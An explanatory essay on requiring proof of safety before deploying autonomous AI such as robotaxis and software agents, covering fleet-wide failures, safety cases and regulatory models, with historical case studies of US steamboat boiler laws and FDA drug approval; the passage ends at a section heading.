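# Autonomous AI in everyday infrastructure: how large deployments fail, and the case for requiring safety first

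## Autonomy, infrastructure and proof of safety

An autonomous AI system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, are the most visible kind. Software agents, another kind, use a language model to run commands, edit files and change online services while customers are using them. Developers often release such systems before anyone can confidently estimate how often they will fail, and governments disagree about whether to allow this.

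Robotaxis show the scale of deployment most clearly. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, as DiMauro reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). In November a company spokesperson said Waymo was providing "over half a million trips each week", according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch. The Chinese company Baidu's robotaxis drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter of 2026 and had reached 30 cities by October, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news article on the company's results.

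### What makes a system autonomous

Autonomy in this sense depends on what a system is permitted to do on its own, and has little to do with how intelligent it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A program that can only call a calculator has hardly any intelligence, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. A leading AI model that could write a whole application has hardly any autonomy if it must consult its user before every step.

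*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working platform on which coding agents help scientists run large computations. The agents have three autonomy settings. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes and the user makes them. At "approve", the default, it works freely inside the user's project folder but asks before making riskier edits or submitting a computation. At "autopilot", it acts without asking. The developers have so far left autopilot off for every class of action.

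An agent is more autonomous in practice than on paper if the person approving its actions clicks "yes" to everything. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes this point about human sign-off at banks and similar firms. It proposes measuring how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they catch wrong proposals that testers have planted and blocked from taking effect. People tend to pay less attention to a system that usually works (automation complacency), so approvers who check proposals carefully in the first month may barely check them by the twelfth.

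The common vocabulary for automated driving comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while a human driver supervises throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, the system must stop the car itself when something goes wrong.

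When a Level 4 car cannot determine how to proceed, a person can advise it over a network, which is called remote assistance. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops in front of a large object, and a remote assistant looks through its cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to go on. The car remains autonomous because it still does all the steering and braking, but it depends on a working connection and on someone being free to answer.

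### Infrastructure and scale

*The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a literature review for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, defines critical infrastructure as the systems, both physical and digital, that a country's security and its people's welfare depend on. Power grids, transport networks and water systems are examples. Everyday infrastructure is a somewhat looser term for services that people rely on daily and cannot easily replace at short notice. It includes card-payment networks but not video-streaming services, however many subscribers they have, because an evening without streaming does people little harm. Infrastructure services also depend on one another. A power cut can take out traffic lights, phone masts and card readers within minutes, and the review singles out this kind of cascade as characteristic of the whole field.

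Judged by whether people have substitutes, robotaxis are not yet a vital service in most cities, because a stranded passenger can find a bus or another taxi. Waymo (2026) was therefore premature in calling its product "a vital service that people have come to rely on" when it raised $16 billion in February. But the streets that robotaxis use are infrastructure by any definition, and a robotaxi that blocks one affects people who never ordered a ride.

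Faults in autonomous vehicles disrupt a city more as the fleet grows. Suppose that each vehicle spends one hour in a thousand stuck in a traffic lane with a fault (an invented figure). With ten vehicles, the city has a blocked lane about 1% of the time, and hardly anyone notices. With ten thousand equally reliable vehicles, about ten are blocking a lane at any given moment.

If each vehicle in a fleet of ten thousand is stuck 0.1% of the time and the faults are independent, the number stuck at any moment stays close to ten. The chance of finding thirty or more stuck is about one in four million, so a city could at least plan for these faults. But vehicles that run the same software over the same phone network do not fail independently. If a shared fault, such as a bad update or a lost connection, also stops the entire fleet for one hour in ten thousand, each vehicle's downtime rises only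 to about 0.11%. That change would be easy to miss in the fleet's averages, even though all ten thousand vehicles would be stuck at the same time for nearly an hour a year.

In a common-cause failure, one fault or event disables many units at the same time. This has already happened on a small scale. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2023 incident in which about ten robotaxis stopped at once in a San Francisco neighbourhood and could not clear the road.

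### Why a stopped machine is not always a safe one

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as places, weather, speeds, times of day and types of road. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A safety claim holds only inside the domain, so ten million safe miles in a dry, sunny city are weak evidence that a vehicle can drive safely in snow.

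A car can also leave its domain during a trip, when fog comes down or roadworks cover the lane markings. Nobody can list in advance everything a car will encounter on a street. In August 2026, as Waymo's cars were spreading to 15 American cities, The Star reported in *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) that the cars kept meeting situations for which they had no script. For software agents, the nearest equivalent of a domain is what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the action space, meaning the tools, permissions and systems within an agent's reach. Listing what an agent can do is less useful than listing the circumstances in which it does it well.

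When an automated vehicle cannot continue, it should enter a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. The vehicle might pull onto the shoulder of a motorway or just stop in its lane.

The definition is about crashes, but a stationary car can do harm without hitting anything. Tandon and colleagues describe a 2026 case in Austin, Texas, in which a robotaxi reportedly stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance crew on its way there. Kröger and Brettin (2026) write in *Automated vehicles* that a minimal risk condition is the least risky state available at that moment, which may still be unsafe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) does not count a stop as a "minimal risk maneuver" if the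 vehicle makes it without first analysing its surroundings.

After a vehicle stops, someone has to get it moving again. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly thirty reasons why a vehicle might stop, including flash ice, software errors, unruly passengers and a lost radio link. They found no detailed requirements in European or American rules for what should happen next. A lost radio link is particularly awkward because it stops the vehicle and also cuts off the remote operator who would normally release it.

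Stopping can be a problem for other systems too. An aeroplane cannot safely stop in flight, and a software agent that halts halfway through moving customer records from one database to another may leave neither database usable.

### How developers show that a system is safe

Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It usually begins with hazard analysis, in which engineers look for failure modes, the ways a system can go wrong. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, name two classical techniques. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from a bad outcome, such as a robotaxi blocking the exit of a fire station, and work backwards through the combinations of events that could produce it. In failure mode and effects analysis, they take each component, ask how it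 could fail, and trace what would follow.

A fault tree can also help show how much protection a backup adds. Suppose a vehicle loses contact only if its main radio link and its spare are both down, and each is down one hour in a thousand. If the two fail independently, both are down one hour in a million. But if both rely on the same phone mast, one power cut there disables both links, so the spare adds almost no protection.

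Testing comes next, in simulation, on closed tracks, or on public roads with a person ready to step in. It mostly covers hazards that somebody has already thought of. An operating record, the system's history in real use, can reveal others, but the public bears the risk while the record builds up. After *n* trips with no serious failure, we can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. (If the rate per trip is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trips in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*.) Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes three million clean trips, which is six weeks at half a million trips a week but almost 58 years for a newcomer running a thousand. The formula assumes that trips are alike and independent, which is untrue when failures share a common cause, and that the software stays the same, though all developers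 change theirs.

Since no single kind of evidence is enough, engineers in several industries combine what they have in a safety case: a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry was the first in the country to adopt the method formally, in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that gets from the evidence to the claim. An invented fragment for a robotaxi might run:

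- Claim: inside its service area, the vehicle clears the way for an ambulance coming up behind it within ten seconds.
- Argument: the vehicle can detect an ambulance by its siren or by its lights. Either is enough to start pulling over in time, and the tests cover every speed, road type and kind of weather in the operational design domain.
- Evidence: the results of 2,000 track tests, plus a log of every ambulance that the vehicles met during a six-month trial with safety drivers.

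When the reasoning is laid out like this, people can challenge it. If the company tested only with Californian sirens, for example, the argument does not hold in London, even though every test result is correct.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case exists only to rubber-stamp a decision already made. They want developers to start the case at the beginning of the design and maintain it until the system is taken out of service. They point out that aircraft engineers' confidence in an aeroplane's safety comes from decisions made throughout its development, with testing only one step among many. This approach is harder to apply to general-purpose AI models because, as Lee and colleagues note, developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it.

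### Who checks, and when

Governments can require all, some or none of this evidence. The main options differ in what has to happen before launch and who judges whether the evidence is good enough.

| Rule | Before launch | Who judges the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No prior check | Nothing | Nobody |
| Self-certification | The developer declares that the system meets a standard | The developer |
| Independent approval | The developer submits evidence and waits for permission | A regulator or outside assessor |
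| Staged deployment | The developer starts small, and expands only if the evidence from the last step is good enough | A regulator, or the developer itself |
| After-the-fact control | Nothing | Courts and regulators, through liability, recalls, fines and incident reports |

Real systems mix these methods, and a country that requires approval will normally keep recalls and lawsuits as well. For automated vehicles, Kröger and Brettin contrast Europe, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on the market, with the United States, where manufacturers assess themselves and publish voluntary safety reports. A safety case fits either approach. A draft of the SELF DRIVE Act that two members of Congress released in January 2026 would require manufacturers to complete a safety case for each version of their driving system and give it to the regulator on request. They would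 not need anyone's approval before selling the vehicle, as the law firm Sidley explained in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

Safety as a precondition is the rule that a system may not be deployed until its developer or operator has shown that it meets a safety standard. The company bears the burden of proof, so a regulator in doubt can refuse approval without proving that the system is dangerous. The proof applies to a particular version, for a stated use, in a stated operational design domain, so a new city or a major update may require new proof. The company must convince someone who can refuse approval and does not profit from the launch, so self-certification does not satisfy the rule, at least on this strict reading. Staged deployment can satisfy it if an independent body controls each step and the first step also requires proof. Critics object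 that delay can lead to deaths and that approvers make mistakes.

The standard can allow some risk, since no taxi, medicine or power station is free of it. A regulator might require that robotaxis cause no more serious injuries per million miles than careful human drivers on the same roads, and a fleet could meet that standard and still injure people every year. Kröger and Brettin describe the question of how safe an automated vehicle has to be as its own research field. For infrastructure, the standard also has to limit how many units may fail together and for how long, because the invented fleet that stands still for an hour a year might easily pass a test of injuries per mile.

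## Steamboat boilers in the United States, 1816 to 1852

In 1838 Congress passed the first federal safety law in the United States. It required an inspector to certify a steamboat's boilers before the owner could get a licence. The law did little good. In 1852 Congress passed a much stricter one, and deaths from explosions fell sharply. Both laws required approval before use, so comparing them helps show what approval has to involve to save lives.

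In the standard account, the historian John G. Burke's "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), an unregulated industry went on killing people until the government stepped in. "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux" (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compared explosions with the distance people travelled and found that steamboats had been getting safer long before 1852.

### Why boilers burst

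The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat happened in June 1816, on the *Washington* in Ohio. Steamboat travel on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries) then grew from about 31 million passenger-miles in 1825 to 1.4 billion in 1852.

Western boats used high-pressure engines, which suited a region with plenty of fuel but little capital or skill. A typical large boat had up to seven cylindrical boilers, each about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch wrought iron. Two flues, pipes carrying hot gas from the fire, ran through the water inside each boiler.

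The tension in the wall of such a boiler is roughly the steam pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness of the plate. At 110 pounds per square inch (psi), that comes to 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 9,240 psi. Good wrought iron can bear several times as much when cold, but riveted seams are weaker than solid plate, and iron loses most of its strength as it nears red heat.

Water normally keeps the flues cool. If the water level drops, the top of a flue has hot gas on one side and only steam on the other, so it overheats and softens until ordinary working pressure can tear it open. This was most likely when a boat stopped. The pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped with it, but the crew kept the fires burning so they would not have to spend time raising steam again. Langlois and colleagues report that explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks. The eventual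 remedy was the "doctor", a pump that kept working while the boat stood still.

Some boilers failed because the iron was poor. Crews could also hold a safety valve shut to get more power, which disabled the only device that released excess pressure. Many of the engineers in charge had served apprenticeships as short as three months. They knew from experience that low water was dangerous, but they didn't know why.

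The *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati on 25 April 1838, just after stopping to pick up immigrants. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the blast threw wreckage and parts of bodies as far as the Kentucky shore, a quarter of a mile away, and 117 of the more than 300 people aboard survived, but Langlois and colleagues give 151 dead.

National totals are just as uncertain. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that explosions killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. The Commissioner of Patents compiled a list of explosions for the Senate in 1848, but some of its entries conflict with other records. According to US Deadly Events, the Commissioner blamed a defective boiler for the 1830 explosion of the *Caledonia* and reported nine deaths, while a scientific journal had counted eleven.

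### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In February 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* at Memphis killed about sixty people, and Congress asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. The Franklin Institute, a society of Philadelphia mechanics and scientists, had started its own inquiry but couldn't afford experiments. Ingham agreed to pay about $1,500 for them. According to Invention & Technology, this was the first time the federal government had funded private research.

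The researchers built a small boiler with glass walls and a larger one of iron, and burst others in a quarry outside the city. They refuted three popular theories:

- Water in an overheated boiler was supposed to break down into hydrogen and oxygen, after which the hydrogen exploded. The researchers found that the water did not decompose.
- Cold water entering a boiler full of very hot steam was supposed to flash into steam and burst it. In the tests, adding water lowered the pressure, and adding more lowered it further.
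- Many rivermen thought that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. The researchers raised the pressure gradually, and the boiler still exploded.

The last result mattered most for regulation, because if a boiler can burst under slowly rising pressure, an inspector can learn something useful by raising the pressure in a controlled test. A second group measured how heat weakened iron and copper. In reports of 1836 and 1837, the Institute recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and staff, and penalties for breaking the rules.

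Few people on the rivers read the Institute's reports. The separate printing of the main report was only 500 copies. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of the Commissioner of Patents' report, which included long extracts from the Institute's work.

### Two ways to approve a boiler

The 1838 law, *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, required boilers to be inspected but set almost no technical standard for passing, such as a pressure the boiler had to hold. Inspectors had to state whether a boiler was "sound and fit for use", and the Act left them to decide what that meant. The amending Act that the U.S. Congress passed in 1852 was far more specific.

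| Subject | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler inspections | Every six months | Before first use and then every year, with further checks in between |
| Pressure test | None | Water pressure of one and a half times the working pressure, for high-pressure boilers |
| Pressure limit | None | 110 psi for a new 42-inch boiler of good quarter-inch iron, with others rated against it |
| Iron | No rule | Stamped wrought-iron plates of a set quality and thickness |
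| Water supply | No rule | Must keep water four inches above the flues, even when the boat is stopped |
| Safety valves | Crew must open the valve at every stop | Inspectors may put one valve beyond the crew's reach; tampering can mean prison |
| Engineers and pilots | Owners must hire "experienced and skilful engineers" | Both need a yearly licence, which inspectors can revoke |
| Inspectors | "Skilled and competent" people whom a judge appoints at the owner's request | Salaried specialists in hulls or boilers, under nine supervising inspectors |
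| Fees | Owner pays each inspector $5 | Owner pays the government $20 to $35 a year; inspectors who take other fees lose their jobs |
| Penalties and liability | Up to ten years' hard labour for negligence that kills; an explosion counts as evidence of negligence | Prison if low water leads to an explosion; owners liable for breaches and known defects |

The 1852 rules covered passenger steamers but exempted ferries and tugs. Freight boats stayed under the old law.

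Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, describes the first system's flaws. The judges who appointed inspectors often lived far from the ports and knew little about the people they chose. Inspectors competed for the $5 fees, and captains could look for a lenient one in other districts. So although the Act required a certificate before use, applicants had a good deal of control over who issued it.

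Punishment after an accident didn't make up for this. In the Act's first decade, prosecutors brought only 18 federal cases and won nine convictions, and in six of those the defendant escaped some or all of the penalty. Passengers rarely sued, partly because many owners couldn't afford to pay damages.

The precise technical instructions in the 1838 Act could be harmful. The Act required iron rods or chains in place of the ropes that worked the rudder, but these made boats so hard to steer that Congress dropped the rule in 1843. The Commissioner of Patents also heard that opening a safety valve by hand, as the Act required at every stop, could set off an explosion.

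The main innovation of 1852 was the hydrostatic test, in which inspectors fill a boiler with water and pump up the pressure. Water hardly compresses, so it stores much less energy than steam, and a weak boiler is likely to leak or split without a violent explosion. But the test can't show whether the crew will later let the water run low, or how strong the metal would be if they did. The rules on water supply and licensed engineers dealt with the danger of low water.

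The supervising inspectors could also make and revise rules. The 1852 Act required plugs of an alloy that would melt and release steam if a boiler got too hot. The Franklin Institute had already found that steam pressure could squeeze some metals out of such alloys, making the alloys unreliable. In 1854 the supervising inspectors banned boilers in which the alloy was exposed directly to that pressure.

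A steamboat's certificate still covered only the use it stated. The *Sultana* was certified for 376 passengers but had some 2,300 people aboard when it exploded in 1865, killing more than 1,500, according to the encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852*.

### How many lives the law saved

The inspectors reported 1,571 deaths on the western rivers in the five years before the 1852 Act and 315 in the five years after. Mashaw points out that the comparison is unfair because the earlier figure came from newspapers, whose counts in the late 1850s were nearly twice the inspectors'.

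Langlois and colleagues used a more consistent series of yearly explosion and death rates for the western rivers. The totals below are those rates multiplied by their traffic estimates. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Period | Law in force | Explosions | Deaths | Person-miles (billions) | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | None for most of the period | 63 | 735 | 3.0 | 246 |
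| 1839–52 | Act of 1838 | 151 | 1,557 | 16.9 | 92 |
| 1853–60 | Act of 1852 | 47 | 578 | 20.8 | 28 |

Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect from the Act of 1838 in their statistical model, although the first fall looks like a success for that law. The first period also ends with a terrible year, 1838, when 282 people died, more than half of them on the *Moselle*.

One statistical model implies that the 1852 Act cut explosions per person-mile by about 65%, after accounting for the year, the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. The effect was no longer significant with assumed start dates of 1848 or 1850, and start dates of 1854 and 1856 gave weaker results than the real one.

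They also projected how many explosions there would have been without the change. Combined with actual traffic, their projection implies about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, but only 47 happened. At ten deaths per explosion, roughly the average under the old law, 84 fewer explosions means about 840 fewer deaths.

That could be too high, because other improvements arrived at about the same time. Doctor pumps, better water gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends came into wide use just before 1852, and the Commissioner's report had recently spread the Franklin Institute's findings. A model with 36 yearly observations can't cleanly separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the law.

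Explosions fell from 16 in 1852 to five in 1853, which suggests that the new law helped, but enforcement had barely begun. In *Steamboat Inspectors*, Scientific American complained in 1853 that most boats in its district still didn't meet the requirements and that inspectors had been "too free and easy". Explosions rose to ten in 1854, so some of the first year's improvement was probably luck.

However, the projection assumes that boats would have kept getting much safer anyway, and the preceding years show little sign of that. Between 1839–44 and 1845–52, explosions per billion person-miles fell only from 9.9 to 8.6, and deaths rose from 76 to 99. If the explosion rate had stayed at 8.6, nearly 180 explosions would have occurred after 1852, and the estimate of 840 lives would be too low.

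The 1852 law probably deserves credit for most of the later fall in explosions, though the exact share is uncertain. A writer in the Claremont Review of Books doubts that the law achieved much, arguing that technology usually brings such gains and that owners had powerful incentives to prevent explosions. Owners did have those incentives, but other people often ran their boats. A U.S. Congress committee made this point in 1840 in reply to the same argument, noting that most proprietors were groups who worked through agents.

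### Whether Congress could have acted sooner

Much of the 1852 standard had been proposed years earlier. In 1817 a panel in Philadelphia recommended testing boilers and locking one of two safety valves, but the state legislature ignored the advice. In 1832 a House committee proposed pressure tests every three months and a rule that engineers keep the pump running at stops. By 1836 the Franklin Institute had experimental evidence to support a standard. A Senate committee recommended many of the eventual technical provisions in 1840, and a bill in Congress in 1843–45 again included hydrostatic tests.

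Congress could therefore have required a pressure test in 1838, although some of the equipment in the 1852 law was not yet practical. If an early version of the 1852 system had cut deaths by the same 65%, it would have saved about 1,000 people on the western rivers between 1839 and 1852. That is an optimistic guess, because better pumps and gauges came late in the period and trained inspectors were scarce.

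From 1825 to 1836, passengers on the western rivers travelled about 1.5 billion miles by steamboat. If steamboats had been kept off the rivers until the science was settled, some of these passengers would have stayed at home, and nobody seems to have calculated what the region would have lost. Others would have gone by stagecoach, which Langlois and colleagues think was considerably more dangerous.

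A hasty ban might also have targeted the wrong boilers. After the high-pressure boiler of the *Aetna* exploded in New York Harbor in 1824, the House considered outlawing high-pressure boilers. Yet up to 1832, explosions of low-pressure boilers had injured more people than explosions of high-pressure ones. The testing system that Congress finally chose was much less disruptive. Passenger travel on the western rivers grew by 39% in the five years after 1852.

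## Medicines: from free sale to approval before sale

Until 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. That year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. In 1962, it also required them to prove that the drug works. Both laws followed disasters and probably prevented others. But economists have argued since the 1970s that the 1962 law kept useful drugs from patients, and the evidence supports at least part of that claim.

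### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Doctors had used sulfanilamide safely and effectively, as tablets and powder, to treat streptococcal infections. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid version, and the company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), a history in the FDA's magazine, the company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. A few animal experiments would have shown that the mixture was toxic, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent could destroy the kidneys.

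The company sent out 633 shipments, the first in early September. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. According to Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the elixir killed 105 people, 71 of them adults. Many of the children had only had sore throats.

Massengill's first telegrams asked for the product back without mentioning that it could kill. The FDA insisted on a stronger warning and put almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to work tracking it down. One salesman in Texas revealed where his stock had gone only after the state jailed him. The searchers recovered 234 gallons and one pint of the 240 gallons, and the remaining 47 pints caused all the deaths. At that rate, the full batch would have killed more than 4,000 people.

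It was legal to sell a poisonous drug without testing it. The FDA could seize the stock only because it was mislabeled. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to recover it. The company paid the maximum fine for misbranding, $26,000, according to EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths*.

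Under the 1938 Act, a company had to file an application with evidence that its drug was safe for a stated use. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) describes three gaps in the law. If the FDA didn't object within a fixed period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling, so a reviewer who did nothing let the drug through. The company didn't have to show that the drug worked. It could also give doctors an unapproved drug for "investigational" use, with practically no supervision.

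Even then, "safe" could not mean harmless. An FDA commissioner later told Congress that applying a dictionary definition of the word would have taken insulin off the market. For life-saving drugs, the agency therefore also considered the benefits, although it couldn't demand evidence of them.

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented thalidomide in 1954, and it became a popular over-the-counter sedative that supposedly had no side effects. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), the drug's American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, applied to the FDA in September 1960. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*.

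The application went to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, who found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for better evidence as the company sent more. In December 1960 she read a doctor's letter in the *British Medical Journal* reporting that long-term users had pain in their arms and legs. According to Upworthy Science, she told the company in May 1961 that the burden of proof lay with the applicant. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961, after doctors linked it to severe birth defects, and the American company gave up its application early in 1962.

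Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, but only about 17 in the United States, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. Most of the American cases resulted from the gap in the 1938 Act. Seidman reports that 1,200 doctors received over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, of whom 624 were reportedly pregnant. Ten deformed babies were born to women who took these tablets early in pregnancy. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

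Some critics think the FDA was lucky. Regulation (2024), a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that the agency had not rejected thalidomide and would probably have approved it eventually. It quotes two drug researchers who believe that even the stricter rules of 1962 would have let the drug through. They may be right, since Kelsey did not predict the birth defects. She held out until evidence arrived from countries that had approved the drug sooner. A cautious regulator can protect its own public this way only if another country approves the drug first.

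Thalidomide rescued a bill that had started with a different problem. Since 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on expensive new drugs of doubtful value. The 1962 amendments made four main changes:

- Companies had to supply "substantial evidence", from well-controlled studies, that a drug did what they claimed.
- The FDA's silence no longer counted as approval.
- Before testing a drug on people, companies had to submit animal results and a test plan, which the FDA could change or stop. Test subjects had to consent.
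- Companies had to report to the FDA after approval as well, as Global Health NOW notes.

Seidman illustrates the growth in paperwork with figures from one manufacturer, Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968.

### Clinical trials as staged deployment

Drug developers now normally test a medicine in phases and expose more people to it only if the results so far are good enough. The numbers below are typical, though trials for rare diseases are often much smaller.

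| Stage | Who takes the drug | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | No people | Is it too dangerous to try on humans? |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 volunteers, often healthy | What dose can people tolerate? |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work, and what are the common side effects? |
| Phase 3 | Hundreds to thousands of patients | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? |
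| After approval | Anyone with a prescription | Does it cause rare or slow harms? |

In Phase 3, researchers usually assign patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo or an existing treatment. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other ways, so a large difference in their health probably comes from the drug.

Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in Phase 3, there is a 74% chance that none of them will have liver failure. If a million people then take it, about 100 of them will have liver failure. Trials also provide little evidence about the people they leave out, who have often included pregnant women.

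That is why regulators keep monitoring medicines after approval, mainly by collecting reports of suspected side effects from doctors and companies. These reports are good at revealing unusual injuries, such as the limb defects that thalidomide caused, but much worse at revealing a modest increase in a common condition. A doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack, for example, has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a randomised trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

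### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a harmful drug, or it can delay or reject a good one. Either mistake can kill people, and stricter standards make the first less likely but the second more likely.

A hypothetical drug would save 2,000 lives a year if it is sound, but it may have a hidden flaw that would kill 10,000 people before anyone noticed. Another year of testing would certainly reveal the flaw. If the chance of a flaw is 5%, waiting would lead to 1,900 deaths on average and prevent 500, so the regulator should approve the drug now. If the chance is 30%, waiting would lead to 1,400 deaths and prevent 3,000. The two numbers are equal when the chance is one in six.

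Officials don't face the two kinds of death equally. When an approved drug kills someone, there is a victim, a product and an agency to blame. When a patient dies because a drug is still under review, the death certificate just names the disease. FDA Commissioner Alexander Schmidt said in the 1970s that his agency could not find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. FDA staff told Seidman about one official who distrusted drug companies and had the power to block heart drugs. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. (Similar arguments about invisible deaths come up over delays to driverless cars.)

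### What the 1962 law cost

The best-known attempt to measure the cost of delay is Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He counted new chemical entities, or drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962, and only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Some of that fall might have happened without the law. Peltzman built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market about two years earlier and the stock of drugs already available. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962, then used it to predict the years after 1962. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year, roughly 25 more than actually appeared, and he attributed the whole difference to the law.

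To value the missing drugs, he used prices and market shares to estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. Each year's new drugs produced a surplus of $51.9 million a year before the law, but only $9.9 million a year afterwards. At a 10% discount rate, losing $42 million a year indefinitely is equivalent to losing $420 million today. The law imposed another loss of this size with each year's new drugs.

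Peltzman weighed this against the money that patients no longer wasted on useless drugs. If exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned the truth. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 had 8.3% of their markets after one year and the same share after four. He also checked the American Medical Association's drug evaluations, which cast doubt on 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 and nine of 94 from 1964–70. Even on pessimistic assumptions, he put the savings at no more than $150 million a year, and probably less than half that.

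Peltzman's final estimate was a loss of $300–400 million a year from reduced innovation, plus about $50 million from weaker price competition. After subtracting the savings, he compared the law to a tax of 5–10% on all drug purchases. These figures leave out drug safety, which he covered in a separate analysis that Seidman calls "highly speculative". Peltzman suggested that Americans would be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster progress.

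The weakest step is blaming the law for the entire shortfall. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), list other possible causes. Chemists might have already found the easy drugs, thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, and better toxicology had made testing more expensive. These would also have affected Britain, which didn't require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues concluded that American regulation had multiplied the cost of each new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which explained just over a third of the total increase.

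So Peltzman probably overstated the effect, but it was still large. Britain introduced safety reviews before sale in 1963, and Grabowski and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on British research productivity. The American effect may therefore have come more from requiring proof that drugs worked, together with tighter control of trials, than from the basic requirement to show safety. The Manhattan Institute has discussed a return to safety-only approval, with more of the evidence on efficacy coming from patients after a drug goes on sale.

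At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson objected to Peltzman's use of sales to measure a drug's value. He argued that doctors often prescribed badly, so a drug's popularity was weak evidence of its medical worth. He also challenged Peltzman to name one important drug that Americans were missing, and Peltzman mentioned two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

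Still, the delay was real. A University of Rochester team compared new drugs in Britain and the United States across nine areas of medicine from 1962 to early 1979 in Regulation's *Rx* (1979). It found three to four times as many available only in Britain as only in the United States. The FDA had told the 1973 hearings that Americans were missing nothing important, but the head of its drug bureau retracted such statements the following year.

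### Faster review and its risks

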